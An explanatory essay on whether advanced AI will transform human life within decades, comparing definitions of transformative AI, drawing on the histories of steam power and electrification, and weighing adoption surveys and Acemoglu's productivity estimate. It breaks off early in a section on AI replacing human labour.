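# Will Advanced AI Transform Human Life Within Decades, and Do Ordinary Discussions Take That Possibility Seriously?

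## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do what people do with their minds, such as reading a contract, planning a route or writing a program. Economists, AI companies and charitable foundations disagree about whether it will change human life within a few decades as much as steam power and electricity did, or more. They also disagree about whether voters, investors and the press treat that prospect as seriously as the evidence warrants. Vague terms make both disputes worse. Two people can argue about whether AI will be "transformative" when one means a change as large as the internet and the other means one as large as the invention of farming.

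### The systems in dispute

Most of the current argument concerns language models, which are programs that have learned to predict text. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a document, using an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that later predictions are slightly better. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks instead of just continuing a passage. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so the term applies to different models as newer ones appear.

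An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Asked to find out why a website crashes, a plain chatbot would only offer advice, but an agent can open the code, run it, read the error message, change a line and run it again.

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists the usual ones, which consist of examination questions, mathematics problems and short programming exercises. It is hard to tell from a high score how useful a model would be at work, so some researchers prefer a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. To find it, they time skilled people on tasks of very different lengths, run the model on the same tasks, and look for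 the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes to do so. The time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks. It does not show that the model could replace a worker for two hours, since failing half of all assignments would be unacceptable in most jobs.

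### Three claims in one sentence

In July 2026, a group of economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a short statement. They wrote that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years, and that this could drive a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement with more than 200 signatures. Two days later it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), which printed the text.

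The prediction that advanced AI will transform human life within decades combines three claims, about capability (what AI will be able to do), effect (how much those abilities will change the way people live), and timing. Each can be true while the others are false.

AI can become more capable without having much effect. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes work by the economist Ben Jones on what would happen if researchers had unlimited machine intelligence. Physical experiments would still take time, regulators would still have to approve the results, and people would still have to adopt them. For example, a model might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trial could still take as long as before.

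AI could also have a large effect without human-like ability in every area. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress enormously, even if it couldn't run a household or a shop.

A forecast of advanced AI by 2040 could mean that the technology will exist by then or that it will have changed the world by then. The foundation Open Philanthropy, in a note on what it means by transformative AI, expects only a decent chance that developments in the next few decades will more or less lock in a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The change itself may come later. The foundation compares this to 1810, when the eventual result of industrialisation may already have been almost guaranteed even though most people's lives had barely changed.

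The economists' statement commits its signatories to very little on any of the three, because its verbs are "may" and "could". Someone who thought the whole sequence had a one in ten chance of happening could have signed it honestly. Michael Spence, one of the laureates, stressed how uncertain the size and timing of the impacts are.

### Definitions by effect, by growth and by work

The most influential definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky (2016), who described it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He reached this definition while choosing priorities for Open Philanthropy, by asking which developments in history had mattered most and whether anything in the future could compare.

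Since this leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or more than half of world wages.
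- It is itself the main driver, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky concedes that neither version strictly implies the other. The item about jobs describes what AI can do, so AI could meet the detailed definition even if every government banned machines from paid work. The short definition could then remain unmet, because it depends on what happens to the world.

The comparison with the industrial revolution sets a higher standard than readers tend to realize. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser charted six long-run measures of human life: life expectancy, income per head, extreme poverty, energy use, military capacity and the share of people living in democracies. World income per head, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy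 changed by perhaps five years in all the centuries before industry, then rose by about 36. A universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, so although it would be magnificent, it would not be close to transformative by this standard.

Economists often prefer a threshold they can measure using national accounts. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), the draft of *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), mentions one proposal under which real output would have to grow by at least 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. At 30 per cent, an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent.

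The same three economists have also used a much lower threshold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital) to at least three to five times its historical rate. If that rate is about 1 per cent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 per cent, which an economy could easily exceed while staying far below 30 per cent.

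Both thresholds are limited by gaps in the statistics they use. Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of output, largely misses free digital goods and improvements in quality, a problem Agrawal and colleagues draw from a chapter by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz. If an AI gives good medical advice for free, GDP does not rise, and it may fall by the fee a doctor would have charged.

Other definitions are based on work or mental ability, including most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI commonly means a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a definition that is easier to test, an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures those skills with the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) keeps the word "transformative"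 but uses it for AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work.

The same system can count as AGI by one of these measures and not by another. The psychological test requires a system to match humans across the whole range of abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the systems scored in 2025 failed it because they were strong in knowledge but very weak in storing long-term memories. Those systems are now out of date, but the test's requirement remains, so a machine with one serious gap could do most of the world's office work and still not count as AGI.

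Definitions based on tasks have a subtler problem because the list of human tasks changes in response to machines. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point this out in discussing the investor Vinod Khosla's suggested threshold of 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. People have probably automated more than 80 per cent of what workers did in 1800, when many worked the land by hand, and later generations found other work. If the list is fixed at some past date, two centuries of slow mechanisation will meet the definition, but if it is updated every year, the definition may never be met, because tasks drop off the list once machines take them over. Karnofsky fixes the list at 2016 and adds a condition on cost, which at least makes clear which of these problems he has accepted.

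### Four hard cases

Older technologies show how much these definitions differ. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) classifies changes that are irreversible in practice by how broad and extreme they are. Nuclear weapons were "narrowly transformative" because they changed one domain, warfare. Electricity was "transformative" because it changed most important aspects of life. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were "radically transformative", the level Karnofsky had in mind, because they changed the trends in measures of human progress.

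| Definition | Internet | Contraceptive pill | Electricity | Farming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution (Karnofsky) | No | No | Not by itself | Yes, by stipulation |
| Irreversible change in most aspects of life (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level) | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Output growth of 30 per cent a year | No | No | No | No |
| Replaces people in half of useful work | No | No | No | No |

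The internet is the simplest of the four. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list it, along with the computer, as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. The internet changed daily life nearly everywhere, but world economic growth continued at about the same pace.

The contraceptive pill is hard to classify, and it exposes a weakness in the measures. It gave women control over when to have children, and so more freedom in education and paid work. Whether this counts as "narrow" depends on whether one classifies it under reproduction or under family, schooling and employment together. Growth thresholds barely capture it, and Muehlhauser's six charts would not capture it well either, since he found no usable long-run data on social life or on how people feel about their lives. Most of these definitions would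 similarly miss an AI that mainly changed friendship, marriage or people's sense of purpose.

Electricity falls short of Karnofsky's bar only if judged alone. According to Open Philanthropy's note, the so-called second and third industrial revolutions were far smaller changes than the one that followed the first. But in the figures Muehlhauser uses, income per head slightly more than doubled between 1850 and 1900 and grew almost tenfold in the following century, when electricity spread. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone count the long growth that followed steam as part of the industrial revolution, so they credit the revolution with gains that electricity helped produce. They also find no clear evidence that any single technology has reached the radical level by itself. Karnofsky's definition therefore compares AI with a cluster of inventions and the social changes around them. This comparison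 is fairer than it sounds, because AI is arguably also a cluster of technologies.

Farming passes Karnofsky's test because he defined the test to include it. It falls far short of the 30 per cent growth threshold because it spread over thousands of years. The industrial revolution falls far short too, since income per head grew by only about 1.6 per cent a year between 1850 and 1900. A change could therefore match the industrial revolution, the greatest change in recorded history, and still miss a growth threshold of that kind. If the threshold were instead a tenfold rise over the earlier growth rate, the industrial revolution would easily meet it, since growth before 1800 was close to zero. Farming fails the work test because, although it ended most hunting and gathering, people did the new work themselves.

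The same case shows that a transformation need not be quick or an improvement. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that the quality of life fell noticeably when farming arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues restate Karnofsky's definition and add that the change must take much less time than the earlier revolutions did, but his own wording has no such condition. It is better to leave the condition out, so that how large the change is and how soon it comes remain separate questions.

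AI as important as electricity would be one of the largest changes in modern history, but it would still not be transformative in Karnofsky's sense, which the term should keep.

### What it means to take the possibility seriously

People can take a possibility seriously by believing it, by giving it weight against other concerns, by understanding what it would involve, or by acting on it. They can do one of these without doing the others.

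Suppose a polling firm calls Ines, a 44-year-old hospital bookkeeper, and asks whether AI will, within the next twenty years, change life more than the industrial revolution did. She says it probably will, so she scores as high on belief as anyone. At the next election, she chooses between candidates based on rents and hospital waiting lists, not AI. Political scientists would say that the issue has low salience for her. When asked to describe the world she has predicted, she mentions faster invoices and driverless taxis. Last month she took out a thirty-year mortgage, relying on her bookkeeper's salary to repay it.

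She misunderstood the proposition, which changes what her other answers mean. She had faster invoices in mind, and those would not change the shape of any of Muehlhauser's curves, so she agreed to a far smaller claim than the one the pollster read out. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered its definition also took it to mean something much more modest, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led them to.

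Karnofsky, unlike Ines, took the possibility seriously in 2016 without saying it was likely. He would say only that transformative AI had at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within twenty years, and he called even that estimate just moderately robust. Open Philanthropy still planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. A one-in-ten chance of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution can deserve more attention than a small change that is nearly certain. So a poll in which most people call transformative AI unlikely does not show that they are dismissing it, just as Ines's "yes" does not show that she has taken it in.

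Polls mostly measure belief, elections measure weight, and market prices reflect the actions of people with money to invest. Action is the hardest of the four to interpret because it depends on what a person is able to do. Ines needs somewhere to live whatever happens to bookkeeping, and she may not know of any sensible precaution she could afford. An investor may buy shares in a chip maker only because he expects other investors to pay more for them next year, without any view about the future of humanity.

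## AI compared with steam, electricity and computers

One of the two main arguments for transformation is that AI is the successor to steam, electricity and the computer. The argument requires only that AI prove useful in most kinds of work and that economies respond as they did to those earlier inventions. It doesn't require machines to think as people do. Optimists and sceptics both draw on this history. Steam and electricity changed how people lived, but steam took about eighty years after its commercial debut to give growth its main boost, and electricity took about forty.

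### Three criteria for a general-purpose technology

The standard test for a general purpose technology comes from *General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth'?* (1995), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The technology must spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. The third criterion matters most in their theory. A better engine makes it worth designing new machines to run on it, and the new machines enlarge the market for better engines, so engine makers and machine designers each have more reason to invest as the other advances.

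AI has not yet spread to most sectors. In the United States, reported use ranges from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But steam would also have failed a test of current use for a very long time. In 1870, a century after James Watt patented his improved engine, almost half of Britain's steam power was in mining and cotton textiles, and Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, finds that it had barely reached farming or most services. This criterion concerns how widely people could use a technology, and language models can already do some of the work in any job that involves reading and writing.

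AI easily passes the test of improvement. The economist Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that the models of 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers and credits a recent one with solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous open questions in mathematics) in 88 hours. Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee reliability in accounting, but no earlier technology improved nearly this fast. The coal that a steam engine burned for a given amount of power fell from about 30 pounds before Watt to 2 pounds in the early twentieth century, a fifteenfold gain that took well over a century.

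The evidence on further invention is thin. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites studies in which business formation rose by 10 to 20 per cent in industries where AI can do much of a founder's work. But these studies count applications and registrations, and many registered businesses never hire anyone. In job records up to the first quarter of 2026, Esposito and Zhang, who work at the company micro1, found no difference between industries that language models affect a lot and those they affect little. Their model predicts this result at the present stage of adoption, but they admit that a technology with no effect on jobs would produce the same result.

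AI therefore looks likely to qualify, but qualifying settles less than people suppose, since the internet qualified without speeding up world growth.

### What steam added to growth, and when

Crafts splits steam's contribution to growth into two parts. The first comes from each worker having more engine power, and he weights it by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines. The second comes from power getting cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Multiplying the £3.9 saving by the 9.66 million horsepower in use in 1910 gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Over forty years, this is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. He repeats the calculation for railways and adds the results.

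| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

*Steam's contribution to the growth of British output per worker, in percentage points a year (Crafts).*

Steam added almost nothing to economic growth during the decades usually called the industrial revolution. Watt took out his patent in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital stock. The early engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, while water power was cheap. High-pressure engines were not profitable in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler arrived in the early 1840s.

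Computers added more to productivity growth than steam did, and sooner. Steam never added more than 0.38 percentage points a year. In the American figures that Crafts uses for comparison, information technology added 0.68 points a year between 1974 and 1990, and 1.79 points a year between 1996 and 2001.

His totals leave out spillovers, such as the gains from larger factory towns and cheaper shipping, which he thinks may have been substantial after 1850. Including them would make steam look more important, but it would also strengthen his finding that the gains came late. Statisticians also count quality improvements in computers that nobody measured for steam engines, which slightly exaggerates the gap between the two technologies.

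The forecast that AI will be "as big as steam" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean adding less than half a percentage point to yearly growth, or it could mean one of the largest changes in history, which is what a century of such growth amounted to, together with the railways, steamships and cities that came with it. A technology could match steam and still look disappointing in the national accounts every year.

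### Why factories gained so late from electric motors

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and they put machines where the shafts ran. When they first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with one big motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they saved some fuel but gained little else.

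The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on a single storey and arrange machines in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the whole floor. But this required new buildings, new habits and engineers who knew how to design such a factory, and few owners wanted to tear down a sound building. The first commercial generating stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories did not get their main benefit until the 1920s.

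Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the electrification era in the United States from 1894 to 1930 and the information technology era from 1971. They found that productivity growth tended to be lower in these two eras than at other times, with a slowdown at the start of each. The slowdown was worse in the information technology era. Computers also spread less evenly across sectors than electricity had, even though their price fell much faster.

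That slowdown puzzled economists. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the puzzle became known as the Solow paradox. Crafts thinks it came more from impatience than from computers themselves. He argues that computers had an effect quite quickly compared with steam, and that the real paradox may be that people expected so much of them.

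Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a different explanation, based on measurement, in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a company of 100 people assigns ten of them to redesign its processes around new software for two years. The national accounts record the output of the other ninety but the labour of all hundred, so measured productivity falls by a tenth, even though the ten are building something valuable. If the redesign works, output later rises without any new recorded investment, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. After correcting for such hidden investment in computers and software, the three economists estimated that the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 per cent above the official figure.

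It is hard to tell early on whether AI is following the J-curve, because productivity also dips at a company that spends two years on a redesign that never works. Weak productivity figures today are compatible with a later boom but are not evidence for one.

New firms also matter, because they have no old layout to tear out. Esposito and Zhang used American census records to follow firms by the year in which they first employed anyone. Between 1982 and 1998, new firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost nearly a million. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later held 42 per cent of payroll jobs. Most of these firms had nothing to do with computing. Esposito and Zhang also compared industries by how much computers could automate. Established firms in the exposed industries were falling behind by 1982, but the evidence that new firms later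 made up the difference is too imprecise to be convincing.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a forecast on this history in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity, but they expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, even if the models keep improving fast.

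A "normal" technology can still do harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) lists some of the problems that have normally come with powerful technologies, including investment bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a dangerous period before regulators catch up.

The argument divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Narayanan's slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example and a limit for each stage.

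| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI in it | Studies of how much users gain | The gap between capable and reliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, safety |
| Adaptation | Software that fits each person closely | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

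Methods can improve very fast because a computer can run the experiments. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed about three hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have taken some twenty years to develop because each version has to be tested on real roads.

An AI method has to work reliably before it can become a useful product. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job does not consist of answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a skill is to test, the less it tends to resemble professional work, so people who follow benchmarks overestimate how close AI is to doing that work.

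Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The hospital software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test the next tool for longer.

Adaptation is the slowest stage because it requires people to agree with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They also report that AI often speeds up a part of the work that wasn't a bottleneck, because earlier software had already sped it up. In a lawsuit, for instance, both sides may use AI to produce twice as many documents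 without the case ending any sooner.

Slow adoption also holds back invention. Narayanan argues that models have already learned most of what they can from the internet, so further progress in many fields requires practice in real workplaces, which can't happen until employers adopt the product.

Their most important premise is that the bottlenecks lie outside the technology itself. If the delay comes from liability law, hospital committees and the time people need to change their habits, a more capable model doesn't shorten it much. So in 2025 they told readers not to count a disappointing new model as evidence for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. This is consistent, but it means the theory can be tested only by watching adoption, not by several years of news about AI capabilities. They concede that their whole theory could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI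 learns to improve itself.

### How fast people and firms have taken it up

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch in November 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who expect rapid diffusion often start with this figure. Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual chart of it misleading because it compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are of little use until one's friends join, and with Netflix, which charged from the start. The early users were also curious people trying something free, and a year later the count had apparently only doubled to 200 million.

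But the slowdown in growth that Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to was temporary. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, although a weekly user may ask only one question.

Use per person has been much less impressive. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like), but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI still looks far quicker to spread than personal computers, which had reached just 20 per cent of adults three years after their launch. But as the essay points out, computers were expensive while chatbots cost little or nothing, and computers might come out ahead if hours of use were compared instead. Almost a year after the release of OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, under 1 per cent of ChatGPT's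 users used them on any given day.

Surveys differ on how much AI use at work had grown by 2025. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from a company that sells AI, states that 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work, double the share in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reports that the share of working-age adults who used generative AI at work every day rose only from 12.1 per cent in August 2024 to 12.6 per cent a year later. Both can be true if many people try AI but few come to depend on it.

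The largest official survey of American firms changed its question about AI in late 2025, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. The Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". On 17 November 2025, according to Dror Poleg, who tracks the results, it began asking about use in any business function. A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one. TechInformed reports that the share of firms saying they used AI almost doubled between surveys. Most of that increase came from the change of question.

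AI use has grown steadily under the new wording. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at between 17 and 20 per cent of firms from December 2025 to May 2026, and at 37 per cent of those with 250 or more employees. TechInformed gives just over 21 per cent for the second quarter of 2026. Firms also seem to have become better at predicting their own use of AI. At the start of 2025, under the old wording, about 9 per cent planned to use it within six months, and economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June matched that figure.

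The share of firms that use AI understates how many people work at such firms, because most firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a 2026 supplement to the same survey, reports that 18 per cent of firms use AI, but 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the figure is 50 to 60 per cent. Of the firms that use AI, 57 per cent use it in three or fewer business functions.

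Other surveys give much higher figures because they cover different groups. In a survey of senior executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69 per cent said their firms used some form of AI, as the Japanese technology site @IT reports in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The executives themselves used it for about an hour and a half a week, and 28 per cent never used it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) gives the highest share, 86 per cent, but everyone in that survey had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses. Only 15 per cent of those businesses had fully built AI into their core operations.

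People have thus been unusually quick to try AI, while firms have reorganised around it at an ordinary speed, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. A factory in 1900 that used a new electric motor to turn its old shafts was at roughly the same stage, having adopted the technology without yet reorganising around it. The slow reorganisation so far is therefore weak evidence of how large the eventual gains from AI will be.

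### Whether the slow path ends in a transformation anyway

"AI as Normal Technology" describes a stranger future than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. In one of his slides, Narayanan calls this a near-total redefinition of work and gives the industrial revolution as the precedent. If AI ends up doing most of what people now do at work, while people supervise it, that would seem to count as transformative.

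It would come close to satisfying the part of Karnofsky's detailed definition that concerns jobs, but it would not meet his condition that AI do the work unaided, because people would still specify and check the work. The definition that requires AI to replace people in half of useful work raises the same difficulty, because people who supervise AI are still working, though at a different task.

Narayanan replies with the example of the internet. Most office work now passes through it, which would have sounded absurd in 1990, yet its effect on productivity has been small. AI could likewise be used in nearly everything without making people much richer. The argument is coherent, but it depends on supervision remaining slow and expensive. If one person can oversee the work of fifty, output per person rises enormously.

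Narayanan and Kapoor's timeline of decades is also less sceptical than it sounds. Second Thoughts observes that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered "decades" fast, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that only people in Silicon Valley could consider their view sceptical. They are much nearer to yes than to no on whether AI will change life within decades as much as electricity did. They disagree with people who expect that change within a few years. Some critics think that even this concedes too little. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true. That may be right, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is true.

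### When adoption is sudden

In November 2026, Noah Smith made the more damaging point that technologies usually become economically worth adopting once they reach a certain threshold of usefulness. They then raise productivity very quickly, but briefly, in the places that adopt them. He cites research on electrification and on computer-controlled machines. Productivity can therefore rise smoothly across a whole country while many individual factories and offices change abruptly.

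Esposito and Zhang's model contains a simple version of this threshold. A firm gives a task to AI when the cost of computing plus the cost of human checking comes to less than the cost of having a person do it. If *w* is the hourly wage, *c* is the computing cost for work that would take a person an hour, and *v* is the hours someone spends checking and correcting the result, the firm switches when:

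*c* + *wv* < *w*

Suppose a task takes a worker an hour at a wage of $40, and the computing to do it with AI costs $2. If a worker needs 58 minutes to check the AI's output, using AI costs $40.67 and the firm has no reason to use it. If a more reliable model cuts the checking to 50 minutes, the cost falls to $35.33, and the firm has a reason to use AI for every task of that kind. At 12 minutes, the cost is $10. The drop from 58 to 50 minutes is much smaller than the drop from 50 to 12, but it is the one that changes what the firm does.

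Steam power spread slowly at first, then faster. It became cheaper than water power for manufacturers in most parts of the United States only in the 1850s, according to Crafts, and overtook water in total power in the 1860s. In Britain, steam power grew about thirteenfold between 1830 and 1870, after decades in which it had seemed a technology for mines and cotton mills. Even this growth took forty years, because people had to build and install every engine.

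A new version of a language model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, without that kind of installation, and it may become worth using for many tasks at once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains that some people who expect rapid diffusion also think very capable systems could learn on the job and solve the problems of their own deployment, adapting to an organisation instead of needing it to change first.

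Narayanan and Kapoor agree that deployment is now instant, but they think this removes only one of several delays. The disagreement is about what makes up *v*, the time people spend checking. Some of that time is due to the model's mistakes, and a better model will reduce it. The rest is due to law and liability, such as a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription, and stays the same however good the model becomes. A translation agency might switch within a month of crossing the threshold, while a hospital using an equally capable system might take ten years.

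How closely the thresholds bunch together also matters for workers. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent. When the same gain is spread over seven years, paid hours fall by only a quarter of a percentage point and then recover, because there is time for firms to expand and new products to appear.

### Acemoglu's estimate, worked through

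The MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate of AI's effect in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a rule from growth theory that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Crafts's calculation for steam power follows the same logic.

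The calculation needs three inputs:

- About 20 per cent of tasks in the American economy, weighted by their value, are ones that AI could help with or take over.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those within ten years. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.23 gives 0.046, so AI affects 4.6 per cent of tasks.
- On those tasks, costs fall by about 14.4 per cent. Acemoglu starts from a saving of about 27 per cent in labour costs, taken from two experiments, and scales it down because labour makes up only a little over half of total costs.

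Multiplying 0.046 by 0.144 gives 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over the decade, which is less than 0.07 per cent a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, such as routine writing and customer support, and harder tasks would probably bring smaller savings. Allowing for this, he lowered the figure to about 0.53 per cent.

Other economists have disputed all three inputs. The 23 per cent is the most open to dispute, because it comes from a study of computer vision, where firms often have to pay for a custom system, whereas a language model is ready to use. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept Acemoglu's formula but drew their inputs from a wider range of studies. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his, with a range from 0.07 to 1.24. In *Miracle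 or Myth?* (2024), Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, allowed for wider exposure and faster adoption and estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points a year.

Recent adoption figures seem to give the critics some support. Firms with 32 per cent of employment already used AI by January 2026, which exceeds Acemoglu's 23 per cent with most of the decade still to run. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because Acemoglu counted tasks, while the survey counts all of a firm's employees even if only one department uses AI.

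Hours of use are a better check. The estimate that AI took up 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours in August 2024 came with an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. This in effect assumes that AI makes each of those hours a quarter more productive. Multiplying the gain by labour's share of costs, as Acemoglu does, reduces it to roughly 0.07 to 0.47 per cent. If workers turned the time they saved into extra output, the models of 2024 had already delivered between a tenth and seven tenths of his total for the decade. That is a large assumption, since workers can also spend saved time on longer breaks.

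Executives also expect more than Acemoglu does. Those in the four-country survey predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent on average between 2026 and 2028, more than twice his figure in less than a third of the time. But 60 per cent of firms expected no effect, so the average gain comes from the minority that expected one.

Acemoglu's low estimate for AI's first decade falls within the range of what steam added to British growth between 1830 and 1870. If we count only gains in efficiency, as he does, steam engines and railways together added about 0.04 percentage points a year between 1830 and 1850, and 0.20 points between 1850 and 1870. An economist could accept his estimate and still believe that AI will prove as important as steam, provided that AI adds more to growth in later decades than in its first.

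The formula rules out anything like explosive growth. If all three inputs doubled, the result would be eight times as large, or about 5.3 per cent over ten years. That is about half a percentage point a year, less than computers added in the 1970s and 1980s. If AI reached every task in the economy at the same 14.4 per cent saving, the gain would still be under 1.5 per cent a year. Acemoglu's inputs describe cheaper ways of doing existing work, so his total leaves out new products and faster scientific discovery. The rule behind that total is also an approximation for modest changes, and it breaks down in models where AI replaces labour altogether.

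## AI as a new kind of intelligence

The other main argument for transformation rests on the possibility that machines will replace human labour altogether. Steam engines, electric motors and computers each took over some tasks and left the rest to people. AI might take over the rest, including scientific research and the management of companies. If it did, the slow history of electrification would be a poor guide, because electric factories still needed people to design them, run them and work in them.

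### Four premises

The argument assumes that some future AI can do nearly all mental work, that its owners can copy it for the cost of computation, that its earnings can pay for more copies, and that no essential task still requires human labour.

The premise about mental work requires AI to handle the practical side of a job as well as its exams. An AI that passes every accountancy exam may still fail to handle a client who is hiding something. No system yet does nearly all mental work, so this premise is a forecast.

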